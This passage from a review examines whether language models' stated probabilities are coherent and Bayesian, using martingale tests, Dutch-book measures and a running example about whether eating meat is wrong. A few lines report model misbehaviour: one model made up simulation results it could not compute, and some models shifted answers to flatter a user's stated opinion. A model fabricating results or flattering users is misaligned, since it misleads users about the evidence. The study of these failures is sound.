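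This rules out the crudest alternative to Bayesian prediction, but any rule that hedges when it has few observations would probably do well on the same test. The +1/+2 rule did about as well as the reference, as expected, since it is also Bayesian. The test is also bad at detecting the kind of forgetting Gupta and colleagues describe, because averaging over orders removes much of the forgetting's effect.

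### Where the order effects come from

Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order effect to the position labels on tokens. They changed the labels in Qwen2.5-7B so that every example appeared to occupy the same position, without changing the weights or text. The variance of the predictions across orders fell by a factor of 21, while the average loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660, because the model could no longer distinguish the first example from the others.

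They also trained small transformers only on coin tosses, using different kinds of position label. Without labels, the predictions were the same for every order, as the network's design guaranteed. With labels, the variance across orders was at most about one millionth, thousands of times smaller than in Qwen2.5-7B on a similar task. Position labels therefore make order effects possible, but the size of these effects seems to depend on training. A network trained only on shuffled data learns to ignore the labels almost completely, while one trained on ordinary text can use them to predict better.

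The effect of order on the loss also varies by task. On 1,200 multiple-choice exam questions, each preceded by eight worked examples, averaging over 16 orders of the examples reduced the loss by only 0.002 and left accuracy at about 70%. In another experiment, where the prompt contained pieces of evidence in an arbitrary order, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. Someone using a model to analyse survey answers would have to measure the effect on those answers.

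### Does a Bayesian have to be exactly invariant?

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models fail the martingale tests and that the models' predictions are not an exact Bayesian posterior predictive. But they argue that this doesn't settle whether the models predict as well as a Bayesian. A forecaster sees the data in one order, and its score doesn't depend on what it would have predicted if the order had been different. If its loss is barely higher than a Bayesian's, they argue, it is close to Bayesian in the sense that matters for prediction.

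Falck and colleagues want to use the predictions for a different purpose: to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and to let a model fill in missing data without the order affecting its conclusions. They also allow small errors, but for a list of n observations, the error in the quantities that determine the posterior's variance must shrink faster than 1/n, because the variance itself shrinks at about that rate.

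Both positions are reasonable, but a low log loss isn't enough if we want the posterior. After 256 answers, a Bayesian's uncertainty about a share near 60% has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The smaller Qwen model's predictions were off by about 4 points on average, and by 24 points in the worst case. An error of 4 points raises the log loss very little, but it is larger than the uncertainty we are trying to measure.

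Chlon and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much a model's predictions can vary across orders, given its average extra loss. For yes/no data and an extra loss of 0.020 bits, the bound still allows a typical difference of 17 percentage points between predictions from two random orders. The actual difference may be much smaller, but we can't tell from the loss alone.

Averaging over orders wouldn't necessarily stop the drift. Falck and colleagues shuffled the real observations before each run when they checked for drift, and the later simulated tosses still differed from the earlier ones. The two experiments also fed the models different data. Qwen received real observations throughout, which can correct a bad prediction at the next step. In predictive resampling, a model receives its own simulated answers, so an error at one step can affect all later steps.

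The Qwen test is also hard to apply to the question about meat because it compares the model with a Bayesian who starts with a nearly neutral prior. A model that has learned about real surveys of moral opinion should start with a more informative prior, and the comparison would count that knowledge as an error. We could instead hide some real survey answers and see how well the model predicts them, with and without averaging over orders. This would measure how much accuracy the model loses to order effects when predicting real opinions, but not how uncertain it is about the population's share.

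### Asking the same question many times

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coin tosses. They asked a model to answer the same question up to 100 times in a single list, with each answer becoming part of the prompt for the next. At every step, they read the model's exact probability for each option. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and repeated part of the experiment on OLMo-3.1-32B.

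The average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues compare this to the warm-up period of a statistical simulation, which researchers discard. They note that a level average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

Two methods reduced the drift. *Answer seeding* starts the list with answers the model gave when asked the question several times in the ordinary way, in separate conversations. Five seeds removed most of the early drift. The second method, further training with a *self-consistency loss*, takes two positions near the start of the list and trains the model so that its average prediction at the earlier position matches the one at the later position. Training used only questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but drift also fell sharply on two other sets of questions.

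It is less clear that the predictions settle on what the model "really" believes. On CommonsenseQA, Llama got 78% of questions right when asked once, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues used the long-run average of an unseeded list. Five seeds restored accuracy to 78%. The seeds must have changed where the predictions settled, because accuracy rose by 28 points. Kim and colleagues argue that seeding leaves the long-run belief unchanged on average and just helps the model reach it sooner, but then averaging over many seeds would give the same answers as the unseeded list.

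Less drift didn't always mean better calibration either. The table gives the calibration gap, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. The three list methods are ordered from most to least drift.

| Method | Llama, accuracy on CommonsenseQA | Llama, gap on CommonsenseQA | OLMo-7B, gap on TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 78% | 0.107 | 0.335 |
| List, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 | 0.094 |
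| List, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.151 |
| List, five seeds, extra training | 77% | 0.067 | 0.299 |

Extra training gave Llama its best calibration on CommonsenseQA. For OLMo on TinyMMLU, a short version of a broad exam, the list with the most drift had the smallest gap, although only 44% of its answers were right. The samples had only 100 to 200 questions, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property makes a model consistent with itself but not necessarily well calibrated, and that a stable belief can be false.

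The training objective has a similar limitation. A model that gives the same probabilities at every position satisfies it perfectly, whatever those probabilities are.

The results are harder to interpret because the prompts instructed the models to choose a probability for each option and then draw every answer independently, ignoring the previous ones. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would never change its prediction, so its martingale posterior would be a single point. The early drift shows that the models didn't fully follow the instruction, and the later stability may just mean that they had started to follow it.

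We could use the same method to ask a model 100 times whether eating meat is wrong, since no step requires a correct answer. But all 100 answers would come from one model rather than 100 people. If the share of "yes" answers settled at 60%, that would describe how the model answers this prompt. We would need a separate argument to treat it as an estimate of public opinion or as a credence that eating meat is wrong.

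### A network that ignores order but still drifts

TabPFN, the predictor for data tables, ignores the order of its past data by design, so order dependence can't explain its apparent departures from the martingale property. TabPFN is a practical example of the gap that Mittal and colleagues identified in such designs. The departures look small, and the evidence for them comes from inspecting plots of TabPFN's predictions. Ng and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

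Ng and colleagues use TabPFN for every step of the simulation, but Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, use it only for the first prediction. They cite the failures that Falck and colleagues found in language models. After each simulated observation, they update the prediction with a separate formula that has the martingale property exactly. This is also much faster, because the network runs only once on the original data.

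Nagler and Rügamer tested their intervals for the 90th percentile, which had a target coverage of 90%, on eight real data sets. Coverage was between 79% and 99%, compared with 57% to 90% for a method that resampled the data and reran TabPFN each time. The true percentiles were unknown, so they substituted predictions from TabPFN on a larger part of the data. In simulations with known answers, coverage was usually close to the target but fell to around 80% in some of the smallest samples.

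A drawback of this repair is that the width of the intervals depends largely on the size of the formula's steps, not on the network. Nagler and Rügamer choose the step sizes using statistical theory. When they tried a schedule in which the steps shrank faster, the intervals became much too narrow.

We could repair a language model's predictions in the same way. Suppose it predicts a 69% chance that the next person will answer "yes" to the question about meat. We could then simulate the remaining answers with a Pólya urn that starts from that figure, instead of with the model. The long-run share of "yes" answers has a standard deviation of 17 percentage points if we give the 69% the weight of six earlier answers, and 2 points if we give it the weight of 600. Both simulations have the martingale property, and the 69% alone gives us no reason to prefer either.

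## Dutch books and the coherence of stated probabilities

Suppose a model gives a probability of 60% to "eating meat is wrong" and, in a separate conversation, 50% to "eating meat is not wrong". The two should add up to 100%, not 110%. Checking for drift or order effects would not reveal this mistake. Coherence also requires the probabilities of logically related claims to fit a single distribution.

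Someone who bet using the model's probabilities as fair prices would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if eating meat is wrong, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it isn't. Only one ticket pays, so they would spend $1.10 to get $1 back. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own probabilities but certain to lose money together. Nobody knows how to settle a bet on whether eating meat is wrong, but the buyer would lose 10 cents whichever answer is right.

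### De Finetti's theorem

Stated probabilities are coherent when some probability distribution agrees with all of them. A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced at the stated probabilities, that is sure to lose money overall. De Finetti proved that, for any finite set of claims whose logical relations we know, a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent.

If the prices come from a probability distribution, no Dutch book is possible. Every bet has an average profit of zero under that distribution, so every combination of bets does too, and a combination that averages zero can't make a profit in every possible case. Conversely, if the prices don't come from a distribution, a Dutch book always exists. Each list of prices corresponds to a point in space, and the coherent lists form a shape with flat sides and no dents. A flat plane can separate any point outside the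 shape from the shape, and the direction of that plane gives the stakes for a Dutch book.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure incoherence, as Andrews had proposed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Their measure is the largest profit that an opponent could guarantee per unit staked:

profit = max over stakes b, with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

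Here pᵢ is the model's probability for claim i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and 0 otherwise. A negative stake is a bet against the claim.

In one worked example, a model assigned three probabilities to a stock's return on the next day, measured in units of its recent standard deviation: 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two parts add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the whole. An opponent can buy a bet that pays a third of a unit on each part, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a bet that pays the same amount on the whole for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the opponent receives a third of a unit and pays out the same amount, and otherwise neither side pays anything. The opponent keeps about 0.011 in every case.

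The sure profit per unit staked also measures the distance from coherence. Raising both parts by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 makes the three probabilities consistent, and no smaller adjustment would. For the answers of 60% and 50% on the meat question, the sure profit is 0.05 per unit staked, and the nearest coherent answers are 55% and 45%.

The measure depends on which questions we ask. Adding a question can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so a model that looks coherent on a few questions may be incoherent on a larger set.

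### How incoherent current models are

Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they showed a model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They used four ranges of return, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked each question in a separate conversation. They tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and asked 365,100 questions across all the variations.

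They studied GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, in the most detail because early tests suggested it was unusually coherent. The average sure profit against it was 0.002 per unit staked, and on 6 of the 100 stock-days the profit was at least 0.01. Rounding could account for only 0.00005. For the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, the average was 0.199, about a hundred times as much. A model that gave 70% to both an event and its opposite would allow about the same sure profit.

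Accuracy varied much less. The average squared difference between the probability and the outcome ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but of the 105 pairs of models, 101 clearly differed in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. Daily returns are hard to predict, which probably limits how much accuracy can vary on this task.

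Incoherence also rose when the questions had more logical links. Asking about two stocks together, or about several days, gave an opponent a higher profit than asking about each separately. More questions allow more bets, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of the same size. The sets with one more logical link between their events still gave a higher profit.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on GPT-OSS-120B:

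| Change | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to start from those frequencies and adjust | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
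| Average five separate answers | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Usually higher, by up to about ten times |

The irrelevant remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". In one of the most harmful, the user admitted knowing little about forecasting, then gave a gut feeling of 70%. Such a figure may pull every answer towards itself, which would explain the harm. A shift from 50% to 55% is harmless on its own, but if the probabilities of an event and its opposite both shift this way, they add up to 110%. A user who mentions their own opinion when asking a model about meat may cause the same problem.

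These prompt experiments used a single model and a single subject. Li and colleagues found similar errors in questions about labelling texts when they compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 100% by 6.4 percentage points on average, about half the error of Qwen's stated probabilities. Jev's probabilities were biased towards "yes", and those for three exclusive labels added up to 114%. Qwen's token probabilities were biased towards "no", which was the more probable answer for both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A program that acted on such answers could reject both the claim that eating meat is wrong and the claim that it isn't.

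### Losing money over time

Probabilities that are coherent today can still lead to a sure loss if the model's future predictions don't average to its current one. Suppose a model gives the first person in a survey a 50% chance of saying "yes" to the question about meat, and the second person a 70% chance. If the first person says "yes", the model would give the second 80%, and if the first says "no", it would give the second 40%. Its future predictions for the second person average 60%, 10 points below its current one.

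A trader who uses the model's probabilities as prices starts with $100. In the table, each ticket pays $90.91 if the second person says "yes".

| Step | First person says "yes" | First person says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket at today's price of 70% | −$63.64 | −$63.64 |
| Sell a promise to pay tomorrow's ticket price, valued at 60% | +$54.55 | +$54.55 |
| Keep the promise | −$72.73 | −$36.36 |
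| Sell a ticket at tomorrow's price | +$72.73 | +$36.36 |
| Money left | $90.91 | $90.91 |

The trader now holds one ticket and owes the payout on an identical one, so the payouts cancel whatever the second person answers. The trader loses $9.09 in every case, even though each price was fair by the model's own probabilities when the trader accepted it.

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, take this scheme from the philosophers Paul Teller and David Lewis and calculate how much it can extract. Let D be the largest difference, over all events, between the current probability and the average future probability. The largest sure loss, as a fraction of the trader's starting money, is

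D / (1 + D)

For D = 0.1 this is 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%. The loss is zero only if D is zero. The formula assumes that the trader must always have enough money to cover the largest possible payout on everything sold, which limits the size of the tickets. Reason and colleagues prove that no other set of trades does better under this rule.

For a list of survey answers, D = 0 is the martingale property again. In the earlier example of a +1/+2 rule with an added reward for "yes", the current prediction was 66.7% and the average future prediction was 70%. This gives a D of 0.033 and exposes a trader to a sure loss of 3.2%. The new evidence can also be something other than another survey answer. For example, we could ask for a model's probability that eating meat is wrong before and after it reads a study of pain in animals. Its probability before reading should equal the average of its probabilities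 after reading, taken over the results it expects.

### When incoherence changes a decision

D doesn't show whether a gap is large compared with the model's ordinary response to evidence. Reason and colleagues therefore define the *incoherence ratio* as the square of the average shift divided by the variance of the updated predictions. In the example, the average shift is 0.1. The updated predictions are 0.8 and 0.4 with equal probability, so their variance is 0.04 and the ratio is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. The ratio is zero for a coherent model and infinite for a model that always moves its prediction by the same amount, whatever the evidence.

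The measurements of this ratio covered statistical models and fairly small neural networks, not language models. Accurate methods were not always coherent. TabPFN, a predictor for data tables, was the most accurate method on seven of eight data sets, but on all five classification data sets its ratio was at least ten times that of a standard approximate Bayesian method that was usually less accurate.

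Incoherence changes a decision only if it affects the options differently. Suppose researchers want to survey next whichever of several groups will most reduce a model's uncertainty. Their choice stays the same if incoherence adds the same error to every group's estimated benefit, but they may pick the wrong group if the error differs between groups.

Reason and colleagues tested this with two formulas for choosing which data to collect. One starts from the uncertainty in the current prediction and the other from the uncertainty in the average future prediction, and both subtract the uncertainty expected after the update. The formulas are the same for a coherent model, but for eight approximate models they led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions. In a separate experiment with a simple regression model, the formula based on the current prediction led to worse choices than random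 selection, while the other did almost as well as exact Bayesian inference.

A higher incoherence ratio meant greater distortion of the estimated benefits, but it didn't predict how much worse a changed decision would be, which depended mainly on the model's accuracy. The ratio is therefore most useful as a warning to check whether a decision changes when we calculate it another way.

### Updating on evidence

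We can also ask a model for the separate parts of Bayes' rule and check whether they agree. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with token probabilities from base models. One of their examples concerns a speaker's favourite author. The evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers, and the candidates include Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. For two candidates A and B, they calculated

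expected update = log [ P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B) ]

observed update = log [ P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence) ] − log [ P(A) / P(B) ]

Bayes' rule requires the two to be equal. The chain rule doesn't guarantee this for a language model, because text that gives the author before the evidence is a different sequence from text that gives the evidence first.

The correlation between expected and observed updates rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a 15-billion-weight Qwen2.5. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the updates are the right size. Every model updated too little on average, and even the Qwen model's observed updates rose by only 0.48 for each unit of expected update. Suppose its probability that eating meat is wrong is 60%, and it reads evidence that it treats as four times as likely if eating meat is wrong as if it isn't. Bayes' rule would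 raise the probability to 86%, but at this rate it would reach only about 75%. Imran and colleagues suspect that the shortfall is related to their evidence sentences, which were much less probable as text than the authors' names. They also warn against extending the results to larger or instruction-tuned models.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) also compare models with their own probabilities. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors*, they elicit a prior and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, multiply them, and measure the KL divergence between the result and the model's posterior. They conclude that the models do not consistently follow Bayes' rule.

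*From Prompts to Posteriors* also looks for Dutch books, using forecasting questions about politics, technology and entertainment. It checks three rules. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it, and two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, for almost every combination of model and rule, the model broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. When all questions were asked in one conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

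This fits Andrews and Sarkar's finding that incoherence nearly disappeared when they asked about all 14 events at once. *From Prompts to Posteriors* concludes that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting set of beliefs shared between conversations. That seems right, and it limits what a test within one conversation can show. A model that has just written 60% for "eating meat is wrong" can subtract it from 100% and write 40% for the negation. If in the next conversation it writes 30% for the claim and 70% for the negation, both conversations are coherent, but we don't know which number to treat as its credence in the claim.

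The same paper tested longer sequences of updates. In one task, models had to identify an invented protein from experimental results, given the prior and all the formulas needed to calculate the exact posterior. In another, they played Twenty Questions, and the paper compared their final probabilities with those implied by their own judgments of each question and answer. When models answered without first reasoning in writing, their final probability for the correct answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments.

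Written reasoning removed most of this gap. On the simple version of the protein task, the reasoning models came very close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B performed as well as the Bayesian. In Twenty Questions, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. A harder version of the protein task required numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement, but it could not run code and made up simulation results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and gave answers close to the correct posterior.

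These results show that current models can calculate a posterior when the problem is well defined. The prompt for the protein task supplied the prior and the likelihoods, but for the question about meat, the model would have to supply them itself. For example, it would need to estimate the probability that a thoughtful person would become a vegetarian if eating meat were wrong, and the probability if it were not. If these estimates were arbitrary, the posterior would be unreliable even if the model calculated it correctly.

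In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule to moral judgments, judgments of cultural acceptability and forecasts of how conversations would end. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that an action is moral, then reads a new fact that it considers 50% likely if the action is moral and 20% likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability should rise to 79%. When asked directly for the updated probability, the six models gave answers with a typical error of between 20 and 45 percentage points. Atwell and colleagues stress that this measures whether a model's reasoning is consistent, not whether its moral judgments are correct.

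They also added an opinion to the prompt, attributed it to either the user or a named third person, and compared the effects. Another person's opinion may be real evidence, so the sign of flattery is the extra shift when the opinion is the user's. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average extra shift would take a probability from 60% to 74%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it would take 60% to only 62%. They then trained a smaller Llama model on its own most consistent answers. Before training, the extra shift would have taken 60% to 83%, and afterward it would take 60% to only 63%. But the gap shrank partly because the model deferred more to third persons, whose opinions had barely mattered before training and would now move a probability from 60% to 74%.

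### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

A model might give coherent probabilities when someone asks for them and ignore them when making a decision. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four medical tasks. In one conversation, they asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, they gave it the same patient and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

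If the stated probability reflects all the relevant information the model extracted about the patient, also knowing its decision should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. Suppose a model gives two patients a 30% probability of having a condition but diagnoses it only in the first. If patients like the first turn out to have the condition more often than patients like the second, the model's decision reflected information missing from its stated probability. Yamin and colleagues found this kind of missing information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and by about 5% to 6% for the other models.

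The decisions should also shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on one task clearly violated this. Both tests allow for random choices and don't assume how bad a missed diagnosis is. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

We couldn't test a model for hidden information about whether eating meat is wrong, because there are no agreed answers to predict. But we could check whether it recommends vegetarian meals more often when it states a higher probability that eating meat is wrong. If its recommendations never varied with that probability, we would have little reason to call it a credence.

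Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each probability equalled the appropriate average over the possible values of an extra fact about the patient. The models usually did much worse than a simple statistical predictor, and those whose decisions best fitted their stated probabilities didn't necessarily do well on this check. So the probabilities that guide a model's decisions may be incoherent.

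### Training a model to update like a Bayesian

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied whether training can connect a model's beliefs to its decisions. In each of their task's five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user with unknown preferences, then sees which flight the user prefers. An exact Bayesian can calculate the best recommendation in each round. Researchers had trained one copy of Gemma-2-9B to imitate the Bayesian's recommendations and another to predict the user's true choices.

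The copy trained on the Bayesian's recommendations agreed with the Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on true choices. The untrained model was near the chance level of one third. A user's choice can depend on preferences that the earlier rounds haven't revealed, while the Bayesian's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far. The recommendations are probably a less noisy signal, so the model needs fewer examples. By the earlier argument about log loss, enough training on true choices should lead to the same predictions.

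Tsvilodub and colleagues then found that they could read an estimate of the user's preferences from the internal activity of both trained copies, though more accurately in the one with the Bayesian teacher. To test whether the networks used this estimate, they replaced it with a different one and checked whether the recommendation changed as it should. It did so 77% of the time in the Bayesian-trained copy and 52% of the time, which is close to chance, in the other.

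They also fed each network's estimate into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised the Bayesian-trained copy's agreement with the Bayesian by only 2 percentage points, so its remaining errors come mostly from the estimate. The other copy gained 9 points, so its estimate contained useful information that its own choices did not reflect. Training on a Bayesian teacher can therefore produce something close to a working belief, at least in a narrow task. But the teacher needs a known prior and likelihood, and nobody has agreed on these for the question about meat.

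### Whether a next-word predictor can be ideally rational

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that better training can't completely solve the problem. Language models produce text that reflects their next-word probabilities, and Goldstein concludes from this that their predictions about the world are guaranteed to be incoherent, which makes a Dutch book possible. Goldstein also concludes that their choices are guaranteed to be intransitive. For example, a model might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader could then charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back with the option it started with.

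*From Prompts to Posteriors* summarises the argument as a point about sampling. Suppose that, when asked whether eating meat is wrong, a model writes "60%" half the time and "70%" half the time. For the negation, it writes "40%" or "30%" equally often. If the two answers come from separate conversations, they sum to 100% only half the time. Keeling and Street had a similar worry about treating a random draw as a credence.

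One reply is that a model's credence is the average of many draws, not a single draw. In the example, the averages are 65% and 35%, which are coherent. This definition is reasonable, but most users see only one answer and could lose money by betting on it.

Always taking the most probable answer would also remove the randomness, but it would make the answers repeatable, not coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the same questions five times, 95% of its answers were identical every time, and averaging them reduced incoherence only a little. Sampling therefore seems to be a minor cause of incoherence, at least for this model. Most of it comes from the model's systematic responses to differently worded questions.

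The formula for token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples its answers always has some chance of writing an inconsistent number. That supports the word "never" in Goldstein's title. But the chance could be one in a billion, in which case the failure would hardly matter in practice. The sure profit per unit staked is a better measure of how much a failure matters than whether one is possible.

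A larger system that includes a language model could store all the probabilities the model gives, use a program to adjust them until they fit one distribution, and consult the stored values in later conversations. Goldstein's argument concerns next-word predictors and doesn't obviously apply to this system as a whole. Anyone can repair incoherent probabilities this way, but many distributions may be about equally close to the original answers, and coherence alone doesn't determine which to choose.

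### The coherent dogmatist

A model that gives 100% to "eating meat is wrong" and 0% to its negation is coherent, provided its other answers agree with these, and so is a model that gives the reverse. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point about a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd, but no set of bets at its prices guarantees the forecaster a loss, because the opponent would lose if every stock did rise by 150%.

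Dogmatists are also safe from Dutch books over time. Suppose a model is certain that eating meat is wrong and then reads evidence that is 100 times as likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.01 + 0 × 1) = 1

The model's probability would stay the same after any evidence to which it assigns a nonzero chance. Its current probability therefore always equals its average future probability, and D is zero. The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Someone who starts at 99.9% and updates correctly will need very strong evidence to reach 50%, and the theorem gives no reason to reject the 99.9%.

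Dogmatism can also distort comparisons between models. Li and colleagues point out that if a model gives one answer near 100% and the other near 0%, the total will be close to 100%. Answers of 99% and 2% miss by one point, while less extreme answers of 60% and 45% miss by five. They therefore also compared Jev and Qwen only on pairs where both gave similar probabilities, and Jev still came closer to coherence than Qwen's token probabilities did. The question about meat needs the same precaution, because further training may have pushed some models towards certainty.

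## What a model's posterior over moral answers is about

Suppose a model avoids every Dutch book, passes the martingale test and gives "yes" a probability of 60% when we ask whether eating meat is wrong. We still don't know what the 60% is a probability of. It could be a forecast of what a randomly chosen person, or one particular person, would say. It could reflect doubt about who wrote the text the model is continuing. Or it could be a credence that eating meat is wrong. A list of people's answers is direct evidence for the forecast about a random person, but we can't use it to judge whether eating meat is wrong without an assumption that connects the two.

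### Four things the 60% could describe

θ in the earlier sections is the share of people who say "yes". If 60% of adults think eating meat is wrong, then the right probability that the next respondent will say "yes" is 60%, even if there is no uncertainty about whether eating meat is wrong.

A model could instead be predicting one person's values. Suppose 60% of people care a lot about animals and have a 90% chance of objecting to any given use of them, while the other 40% have a 15% chance. A stranger then has a 60% chance of saying that eating meat is wrong. If Maria says that fur farming is wrong, the chance that she cares a lot about animals rises from 60% to 90%, and the chance that she also objects to eating meat rises to about 83%. The chance that any other stranger objects to eating meat stays at 60%.

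A base model also has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. Suppose a page of comments is equally likely to come from a campaign site, where 90% of comments say "yes", or from a farming site, where 30% do. The first comment has a 60% chance of being "yes". If it is, the probability that the page comes from the campaign site rises to 75%. The model's uncertainty in this example is mostly about which site the page comes from.

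Finally, the 60% could be a credence that eating meat is wrong. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) distinguishes doubt about moral matters from doubt about ordinary facts. In one of its examples, Alice can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but not how much she owes to distant strangers, so she is unsure whether she must give the money away. The question about meat usually involves both kinds of doubt. Someone might be 80% sure that farm animals suffer badly and 75% sure that eating meat is wrong if they do. If that person thinks eating meat is fine otherwise, their credence that it is wrong is 80% times 75%, or 60%.

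| What the 60% could describe | How we could reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| The share of people who say "yes" | Ask more people |
| One person's values | Ask that person more questions |
| The kind of author or page | Read more of the text |
| Whether eating meat is wrong | Philosophers disagree |

Researchers sometimes use "credence" to mean a share of opinion. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) study how an AI system could combine several ethical theories. If half of a population prefers a duty-based theory and half prefers a consequence-based one, they give each theory a credence of 0.5. They also lower a theory's credence in situations where a machine would apply it badly. In their example, a small firefighting robot can save either an unconscious patient or a hospital's scarce supply of insulin. The robot lacks the computing power to predict the consequences reliably,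 so the consequence-based theory gets less weight, although this limitation doesn't make the theory less likely to be true. These credences are weights for combining a society's views, which is what Szabo and Modgil need, not probabilities that a theory is correct.

### Why the answers leave the moral question open

Suppose a model's predictions are exchangeable and imply a 75% chance that the long-run share of "yes" is 0.7 and a 25% chance that it is 0.3. The probability that the next person says "yes" is

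0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60

Now add a second unknown, which is whether eating meat is wrong. The predictions fit at least three views about how it relates to the share:

- People tend to track moral truth. The share is 0.7 if eating meat is wrong and 0.3 if it isn't, so the credence that it is wrong is 0.75.
- People tend to err. The share is 0.3 if eating meat is wrong and 0.7 if it isn't, so the credence is 0.25.
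- People's answers are independent of moral truth. The credence can then be any number at all, such as 0.9.

All three views give every list of answers the same probability. For "yes, yes, no, yes" it is

0.75 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3³ × 0.7 ≈ 0.082

After this list, the probability that the share is 0.7 rises to 94%, and all three views give the next "yes" a probability of 68%. More answers make the moral disagreement worse:

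| View | Credence before any answers | After "yes, yes, no, yes" | After a very long list with 70% "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People track the truth | 75% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| People err | 25% | 6% | Almost 0% |
| Answers are independent of the truth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The same argument works for any exchangeable model. Let μ be the prior over the share θ, and let r(θ) be the credence that eating meat is wrong for someone who knows that the share is θ. For a list of n answers with s "yes" answers,

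P(answers, and it is wrong) = ∫ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ r(θ) dμ(θ)

P(answers, and it is not wrong) = ∫ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ [1 − r(θ)] dμ(θ)

When we add the two lines to get the probability of the answers, r cancels. By de Finetti's theorem, the predictions determine μ. They put no constraint on r except that its values lie between 0 and 1. Log loss depends only on the predictions, so training can't select one r over another.

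Someone who had every answer would know the share exactly but would still have to choose r. The answers also don't determine much about individuals or authors. If we know the share is 0.6, we still can't say what Maria thinks, and if a philosophy class and a vegetarian society both have a share of 0.7, we can't use a list of answers to tell them apart.

The proof doesn't depend on the data being yes/no answers, so it also applies to the arguments, confessions, sermons and works of moral philosophy that language models are trained on. If we replace the list of answers with a model's whole training text, r becomes a function of the text and cancels in the same way. Perfect prediction of everything ever written about meat would be equally compatible with any credence that eating meat is wrong.

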